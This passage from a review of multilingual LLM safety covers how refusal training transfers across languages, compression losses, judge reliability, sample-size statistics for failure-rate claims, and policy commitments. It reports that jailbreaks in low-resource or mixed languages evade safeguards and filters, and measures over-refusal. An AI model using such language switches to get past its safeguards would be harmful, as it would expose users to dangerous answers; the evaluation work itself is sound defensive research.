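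All three versions of each model had the same pretraining, so a shortage of text can't have made safe answers impossible in Swahili or Kurdish. The models had learned these languages well enough for safety training to work in them, but English examples alone were not sufficient. The penalty also worked in five languages it had not covered, including Javanese and Thai. On MultiJail, it cut Qwen's average rate of harmful answers in those five languages from 8.1% to 0.5%, compared with 3.6% for English training alone.

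The Swahili figures probably overstate the original problem. Qwen gave safe answers to only 6% of requests in the main Swahili test, but on MultiJail it gave harmful answers to 31% of Swahili requests. A rival method lowered the MultiJail rate to 0.3% but still gave safe answers to only 4% of requests in the main test. The main test may therefore have counted many unintelligible or irrelevant answers as unsafe. If so, part of the rise in safe answers from 7% to 93% came from replacing such answers with refusals. The main experiments also did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the gain could be over-refusal.

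English safety training transferred less in larger models here too. It raised the share of safe Swahili answers by 23 points in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, 11 points in the 3-billion version and 1 point in the 7-billion version. Bu and colleagues suggest that small models share more of their internal workings across languages, while larger ones develop parts that serve a single language. Krasnodębska's Llama results fit that explanation. If so, a bigger model with more pretraining text could need more safety training outside English.

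Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, skip training altogether. They find the neurons whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, then calculate a change to the weights feeding those neurons, ΔW, that makes three quantities small at once:

‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harmful and X_harmless are the inputs to those neurons for harmful and harmless prompts. D is the difference between the neurons' activity on harmful English prompts and on their translations. The first term moves activity on the translations towards the English pattern, the second keeps activity on harmless prompts the same, and the third keeps the change small. The constants γ and λ set the balance between the terms. A formula gives the change directly from a small set of example prompts.

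This repair worked least well in languages where models were already weak. On 313 harmful requests, it reduced Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe answers from 16 to 3 in English and from 39 to 9 in Japanese, but only from 98 to 60 in Bengali. In Llama 3.2 1B, unsafe answers in Hebrew rose slightly, from 109 to 115. Across all seven models tested, the proportional improvement was smallest in either Bengali or Hebrew. Liang and colleagues also found that low-resource languages shared fewer safety neurons with English, which may be why copying the English pattern helped them less.

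Other methods use English in similar ways. *One Anchor for All* (2026) trains only the safety neurons that languages share, using English data, and reports that the gains transfer in models that also process images. *MPO* (2025) trains a model to prefer safe answers in other languages as strongly as it does in its dominant language. Combining MPO with weight editing reduced Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe Bengali answers to 11. But a method may not work as well under a different judge from the one used in its own paper. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public MPO version of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, it gave harmful answers in languages other than English slightly more often than the original model did (3.9% against 3.3%).

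### Losses that come from the tool

Prompt compression can worsen a model's performance in a language even when the model normally performs well in that language. Lukauskas studied tools that make a model cheaper to run by deleting words from long prompts, without changing the model's weights. One widely used tool, LLMLingua-2, was trained on English meeting transcripts to choose which words to keep.

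The test used 300 reading-comprehension questions with matching passages in ten languages. Because models can guess some answers without the passage, the study measures how much of the passage's value survives:

(accuracy with the shortened passage − accuracy without it) / (accuracy with the full passage − accuracy without it)

In Lithuanian, GPT-5.4-mini scored 94.0% with the full passage, 66.7% without it and 69.3% when LLMLingua-2 cut it to about a third. The shortened passage therefore kept only about 10% of the gain from the full passage, compared with 57% in English. In Chinese, the model scored slightly lower with the shortened passage than with no passage.

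Chinese has plenty of training text, and it needed the fewest extra tokens of the nine languages other than English. But when the tool cut passages to half their length, four models from Chinese companies, which train on much more Chinese, had the largest Chinese losses of the eleven models tested. The share of value kept was 82 percentage points lower in Chinese than in English for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 70 to 72 points lower for Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7 Plus. The tool had deleted words that the models needed, and more Chinese pretraining could not restore them.

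When simpler rules cut the same amount of text, either by deleting words at random or by keeping only the start of the passage, GPT-5.4-mini's performance fell no more in other languages than in English, which supports this explanation. Part of the Chinese loss came from the tool cutting more than requested. When set to keep 33% of each passage, it kept 25% in Chinese and 31% in English.

Another tool, XProvence, was trained on examples in 16 languages. Its first version showed no disadvantage outside English with GPT-5.4-mini, even in Polish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian and Ukrainian, none of which were among the 16. The comparison is not quite fair, because XProvence sees the question before it cuts and also cuts less text outside English. A later version, trained on translated data, returned an empty passage for 92% of the Chinese texts at its stricter setting. Multilingual training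 data helped but did not guarantee that the tool would work in every language.

Chimoto and colleagues found that English calibration data can have a similar effect on quantisation with GPTQ. In that case, the scarce data was not the pretraining text but the small sample given to the compression method, which a developer can change in an afternoon.

### Which cause explains which behaviour

Scarce pretraining text best explains failures of understanding and fluency. Models often could not summarise a request in Igbo or write coherent Swahili, and safety data would not teach them these skills. Scarcity also explains some of the quality lost in compression. Plain rounding reduced performance more in Hausa than in English, and pruning reduced it about equally in four languages that had the same amount of training data.

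Scarce safety training, or safety training that fails to transfer, explains why a model complies with harmful requests it understands better than scarce pretraining text does. Refusals improved in Slovenian, Basque and Kurdish without extra pretraining. Pretraining text still limits what safety training can achieve, because a model has to represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests before it can learn to refuse only the harmful ones. That may be why weight editing helped least in Bengali and Hebrew, and why refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together in Yoruba.

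Neither kind of scarcity explains why some models are least safe in English, or why, when they could open web pages, Claude and GPT-4.1 gave about twice as many harmful answers in Chinese as in English. Neither explains why fine-tuning on harmless text weakened refusals much more in Korean than in Bengali. The choice of training examples, the settings and the compression tool may matter more in these cases.

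The repair studies also show that safety training can raise refusal rates in low-resource languages, but they leave open whether those refusals are fragile, because none of the studies then compressed the repaired models or fine-tuned them on harmless data. Refusals in these languages that a model learned through English might survive compression as well as refusals in English do, or they might have a smaller margin over compliance and disappear first.

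### An experiment to separate the causes

The most direct test would be to train models that differ only in how much of one language they see, then perturb them all in the same way. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) provides a way to do this with an artificial language. It duplicates the model's vocabulary, so any text can be written with either copy. The "cloned" language has the same grammar, meanings and number of tokens as the original, but the model has to learn its tokens separately.

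A researcher could train small models on the same English text plus a clone of English that makes up 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the total. Half of the models would receive safety training in English only and half in both languages. Script, tokenisation, translation errors and cultural differences could not affect the result, because the two languages would not differ in these ways. An automatic judge would be equally reliable in both, since software can convert the clone back into English exactly.

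The researcher would then quantise each model to 4 bits, once with English calibration text and once with a mixture, and would also fine-tune it on harmless text in each language. They would count refusals, harmful answers and invalid answers before and after. Safety training in both languages could continue until the model refused about 90% of harmful requests in each, so that different starting refusal rates didn't distort the comparison. If refusals in the clone still weakened more as its share of the pretraining text fell, scarce pretraining text would be a cause of fragility. If they weakened more only in models whose safety training was in English, the missing safety data would be the cause. If the difference disappeared with mixed calibration text, the compression method would be responsible.

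If refusal rates fell from 90% to about 80%, the difference of differences would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 2,000 prompts per language. Each combination would also need several training runs, because models trained on the same data vary by chance.

Success with a clone would not guarantee the same result in real languages, which differ in grammar and in what people write about. A second version could use a real language, training separate models on all the available German text, a hundredth of it and a thousandth of it. German has good tests and many fluent speakers to check the answers, so researchers could study the effects of scarcity without the measurement problems of Tajik or Igala.

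## What can be guaranteed across languages

A developer can measure how often a model fails in a language without knowing why it fails. The measured failure rate supports a promise to users only if the promise is limited to the conditions tested, and a claim like "safe in 50 languages" doesn't specify most of those conditions.

### The parts of a safety claim

Outsiders could check a claim such as "In standard Yoruba, the developer's own 4-bit version of the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests like those in a named test set, as judged by native speakers."

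A guarantee needs to specify the variety of a language, because a model's behaviour can differ between varieties. Qwen2.5 7B refused 89% of harmful prompts in standard Arabic and 30% in romanised Arabic, so a claim about "Arabic" would mislead people who type it in Latin letters. People also mix languages within a sentence. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites an experiment in which mixing languages raised the success rate of attacks by 46.7% compared with English alone. Testing 21 languages separately leaves their 210 possible pairs untested.

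A guarantee also needs to define the behaviour it covers. After safety training, Olmo 3 gave few harmful answers in most languages but refused 45% of harmless requests in Swahili. A complete claim therefore includes separate rates for harmful answers, over-refusal and invalid answers.

The version includes any software around the model. Many chatbots run behind filters, separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, points out in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that nobody yet knows whether safety outside English degrades in the models, in the filters or in both. It therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

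### Average and worst case

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests in each of 20 languages and to 50% in one more. The average over the 21 languages is

(20 × 1% + 50%) / 21 = 3.3%

Weighting by use makes the problem even harder to see. If the weak language accounts for 0.1% of harmful requests, the overall failure rate is 1.05%. That figure is a fair estimate of how many harmful answers the model gives in total, as long as people keep writing in their usual languages. But someone who speaks the weak language faces the 50% rate on every harmful request. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also switch to that language with a free translation tool, so the failure rate in the worst language matters most for deliberate misuse.

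Yong and colleagues show how the two measures can disagree. They took another study's harmlessness scores (higher is safer) for four models from 2022 and 2023 and added each model's worst result.

| Model | Average score | Worst score | Worst language | Languages scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali | 10 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese | 10 |
| Llama 2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi | 8 |
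| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali | 10 |

ChatGPT has the highest average score, but PaLM 2 has the highest worst-case score. Vicuna scored 94.0 in English, so an English test would not have revealed the Bengali result. Llama 2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, and its average and worst-case scores exclude those languages. A developer can therefore improve both figures by leaving out a difficult language, so a worst-case claim also needs a list of the languages tested.

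### How many prompts a claim needs

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 prompts with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The table gives the upper limit on the true rate for some other results.

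| Failures observed | 100 prompts | 300 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

MultiJail's 315 prompts per language are just enough to show a failure rate below 1%, provided that the model fails on none of them. Faruna's test of West African languages used 14 prompts per language, so even a perfect score could not have shown a failure rate below 19%.

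A good model can easily miss the 300-prompt standard by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 prompts without a failure. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. With 1,000 prompts, the developer can allow up to four failures and still claim a rate below 1%, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% will almost always pass.

If a model failed 1% of the time in each of 21 languages and a developer tested 300 prompts per language, there would be about a 65% chance of seeing no failures in at least one language. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% in all 21, the developer needs about 600 prompts per language with no failures.

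Chance also distorts the lowest score. Suppose 20 languages all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each gets 300 prompts. There is about an even chance that at least one will show seven or more failures, a rate of 2.3% or higher. The developer should test the lowest-scoring language again with new prompts before concluding that it is really the weakest.

These limits also assume that the prompts are independent samples of the requests the claim covers. If a test creates 300 prompts by filling 60 templates in five ways each, they carry less information than 300 unrelated prompts. With a 1% failure rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. An attacker doesn't sample at random and may do better by learning from each refusal. A low failure rate on a fixed test set therefore doesn't guarantee safety against a persistent attacker in any language,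 including English.

Running the prompts is cheap. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) gave five leading models 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the European Union's 24 official languages. The 24,000 answers cost an estimated $134.54, or about half a cent each. At that price, running 300 prompts in 21 languages on five versions of a model would cost less than $200.

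Human judges cost much more. Mustafa and Wu report that professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour adapting prompts for RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages. If native speakers earned the same for judging answers and took two minutes over each, the 31,500 answers in this example would cost roughly $20,000 to $57,000. That is a lot for a volunteer who compresses models at home but little for a large developer, since Kanepajs and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at over $100 million.

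### Copies made by other people

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can quantise or fine-tune them and share the result. A test of the original doesn't cover these copies, even if it found no failures.

A test that counts refusals doesn't show how close the model came to complying. A model with wide margins in English and narrow ones in Tajik may refuse all 300 harmful prompts in both languages before compression, then lose many more refusals in Tajik than in English after it.

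Testing one compressed copy of a model does not establish how another will behave, because the damage also depends on the compression method and the calibration text. There are too many possible copies for any developer to test them all.

A developer can still release its own 4-bit version with results for each language, so that fewer people need to make their own. It could also measure the original model's refusal margins and warn users about languages where they are narrow. Margins ranked the risks fairly well in Shewale and colleagues' experiments, though the experiments did not involve refusals.

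People who make copies could rerun the developer's prompts instead of writing and translating new ones. But once prompts are public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then do better on them than on similar requests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protecting test sets and replacing them regularly. Developers might publish one set for people who make copies and keep another private.

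### How reliable are the judges?

The most useful check on automatic judges is a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore's institute led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They turned about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into more than 6,000 translations in nine languages, then tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model judged every answer, and human annotators reviewed its verdicts.

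The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed on no more than 5%. The disagreement rate doesn't follow the amount of data, since Japanese is in resource class 5 and Swahili has far less text.

Comparisons between these languages are rough, however. Different teams annotated different languages, often with few people to cross-check their work, so the Japanese team may have been stricter. The prompts also differed. The Cantonese test contained no jailbreaks, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them.

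The judge's errors tended to make models look safer than they were. Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave harmful information. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what condition the hair had to be in.

If a judge misses half of all harmful answers, finding none in 300 shows only that the true rate is below about 2%. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers will also report about six failures in 300 from a perfectly safe model. With disagreement near 18.9%, an automatic judge can't show by itself that the rate is below 1%. People would need to read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

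Annotators judged an average of 85.1% of answers acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. These rates are far below 99%, but an answer also had to be relevant to count as acceptable, so some of the failures were nonsense rather than harmful. Some results were again much worse than the average. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

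The institutes describe their findings as indicative, partly because they used a single run per language. Both models are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the results are more informative about testing methods than about current safety.

### Translated prompts and prompts written by speakers

Translation can change what a test measures. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 supposedly harmful Latvian prompts that models had answered and found that translation had made two of them harmless, though the answers had counted as safety failures. Translation tools can also soften harmful material by design. Mustafa and Wu report that SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test, switched to another translator because ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers.

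Even an accurate translation keeps the original's cultural references. The institutes' prompts included Japanese media figures and English names, which can seem out of place in Telugu or Swahili. When Canada's institute machine-translated prompts into Cantonese, the output often drifted into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct it extensively.

Prompts that speakers of a language write themselves can reveal failures that translated prompts miss. IndoSafety, for instance, includes seven kinds of harm specific to Indonesia, such as misrepresenting the national philosophy, Pancasila. But native and translated tests often differ in several ways at once, which makes them hard to compare. Mustafa and Wu cite results from FLAMES, a test built around Chinese values. Attacks against ChatGPT succeeded 53% of the time on FLAMES, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese tests. Since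 the FLAMES prompts were also more adversarial, the gap doesn't show how much the cultural content mattered.

Prompts written by speakers of a language are expensive to collect, and the writers can still be unrepresentative. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items on hate speech in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to build. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. A developer could translate most of a test set, have speakers check the translations, and pay them to write a smaller set of their own. Reporting results for the two sets separately would show whether translation affects them.

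Mustafa and Wu's review covers 37 benchmarks, 27 of which test safety. Only seven of those 27 focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that test general ability. Eighteen of the safety benchmarks make no real provision for dialects or mixed languages, and only five systematically measure over-refusal. The dialect count is approximate because when a second person scored a sample of the benchmarks, agreement on dialect coverage was only slightly better than chance (0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Mustafa and Wu then tightened their definitions and revised the scores. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, another systematic review, by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), also identifies scarce datasets and biased evaluation as challenges.

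The quality of a dataset can reverse the expected ranking of languages. In a shared hate speech detection test that Mustafa and Wu describe, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English (0.85 against 0.81). The Bodo annotators agreed with each other much more often than the English annotators did, and the Bodo examples were easier. A high score in a low-resource language may therefore reflect an easy test.

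### What developers have promised

In February 2026, leading AI companies endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in India. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with four Indian developers. One of the two commitments covers publishing data on how people use AI, and the other is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

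According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), participating companies will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages and cultures, but remain free to choose their own tools and evaluation methods. This promise to help build and improve tests is much weaker than a promise to reach a certain failure rate in Hausa, for example. Press accounts mention no list of languages, pass mark or deadline.

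The commitments are voluntary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed them as a possible start towards binding agreements (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, objected that the official outcome left out many risks discussed at the summit.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the multilingual pledge the first of its kind but fear it could become a box-checking exercise. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, regular publication of detailed results, and protection from legal threats for outside researchers. Independence matters because a company that chooses its own languages and methods can choose the ones in which it does well without publishing anything false.

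The Frontier Model Forum's brief followed in July. It deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, where a single harmful answer could have serious consequences. According to the brief, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

It recommends that developers report results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by type of harm, instead of giving one overall score. It also recommends that they publish how often raters disagreed and validate automatic judges separately for each language. These steps would fix several of the problems described above, but the recommendations don't show how many companies already take them.

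Because nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers. Priority languages would get full evaluations, additional languages would get basic ones, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety standard and some targeted research. The number of speakers is one criterion for the top tier, which makes sense for ordinary use but not for misuse, since attackers can use any language. The Forum therefore advises broader coverage for jailbreak tests. However, the brief sets no acceptable failure rate for the minimum standard, and a developer would need one to say that a model had passed.

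Testing is also harder when the subject is dangerous. Someone reviewing a biology question in Swahili has to know both biology and Swahili. Export controls may restrict who can see the prompts, and every translator or translation service could leak them. The kinds of harm that most need testing may therefore remain the least tested outside English.

### Legal duties

EU law offers some basis for requiring results by language. Kanepajs and colleagues argue that models with weaker safety in some languages could lead to violations of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination based on language and requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity. This is still far from a binding obligation on companies. They describe linguistic inclusion as a legal requirement for state institutions, and the link to AI developers comes from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which guides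 how courts read the law but doesn't create duties by itself.

They proposed that the EU's AI Office require developers of the most powerful models to report on abilities in the 24 official languages and on jailbreaks in all natural languages. They thought it too early to require a particular score, because no test was generally accepted. Reporting could come first, as it did with carbon emissions, where stricter limits followed.

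The second half of the proposal is not feasible as it stands. Testing one model on 300 prompts in each of 7,000 languages would produce 2.1 million answers. That would cost only about $12,000 at the price Kanepajs and colleagues paid, but most of those languages have no reliable machine translation and few speakers trained to judge the answers. The tiers in the Forum's brief are a more realistic model for a legal duty.

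The proposal dates from 2024, before the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it can't show what the code requires. The New Delhi commitments also don't establish whether the code or any US state law requires testing by language. A developer would have to check the code and each law, and should not assume that a general duty to assess risks includes a duty to assess them in a particular language, such as Tajik.

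### Practical options and their costs

Most of the protections available to a developer work only while the developer runs the model itself.

| Option | Main cost | Effect on copies that others run |
|---|---|---|
| Test more languages | Native speakers' time | None, unless someone tests the copy |
| Translate requests before checking them | Delay, an extra model call, translation errors | None, unless the operator adds it |
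| Add a multilingual filter | Training data, wrongly blocked requests | None, unless the operator adds it |
| Name the unsupported languages | Almost nothing | A warning, but no protection |

Translating a request into English lets a developer use its strongest safeguards. When Nawal and colleagues translated Igbo requests back into English, the gap between the two languages in how often models opened harmful pages shrank by about two-thirds. Those requests had originally been translated from English, so text written by Igbo speakers might be harder to translate. A developer can limit the side effects of translation by using it only for the safety check and letting the model answer the original request. Kanepajs and colleagues warn that a simpler method, instructing the model to "think in English", can make it less useful on matters specific to a language.

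Filters that read the original language avoid translation errors, but their accuracy varies widely across languages. Mustafa and Wu cite results from RabakBench, a test built for Singapore. WildGuard, an open filter, scored 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil, on a measure that combines how many harmful texts a filter catches with how many of its alarms are correct. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.50% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese. Chinese text is plentiful, so Bedrock's low Chinese score probably reflects what Amazon trained it on rather than a shortage of data.

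Some filters flag prompts that a language model predicts poorly, on the theory that attacks look odd, so they block unfamiliar text even when it is harmless. In an experiment cited by Mustafa and Wu, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali requests and 97.9% of harmless requests in mixed languages. Filters can work much better in languages with plenty of data. Kanepajs and colleagues cite tests of Llama 3 405B in eight such languages, where adding the Llama Guard filter reduced unsafe answers with few or no extra refusals of harmless requests. Before relying on a filter, a developer should measure how often it misses harmful content and how often it blocks harmless requests in each language.

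Naming unsupported languages takes almost no effort and helps honest users decide how far to trust an answer, but it does not stop the model from answering in those languages. One of the two models in the institutes' test officially listed only English, yet it could hold a conversation in several other languages, so anyone trying to misuse it could use those languages too. The developer could block them, but that would take the model away from the people who already have the fewest alternatives. Blocking also depends on software that recognises the language correctly, which is difficult with dialects and text that mixes languages.

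A list of supported languages would be more informative if it gave the upper limit on the failure rate for each. A developer might report a limit of 1% for French after 300 prompts without a failure, 8% for Yoruba after 100 prompts with three failures, and "untested" for Igala. Each entry would also include the version tested, so someone downloading a 4-bit copy could see whether the figures applied to it.
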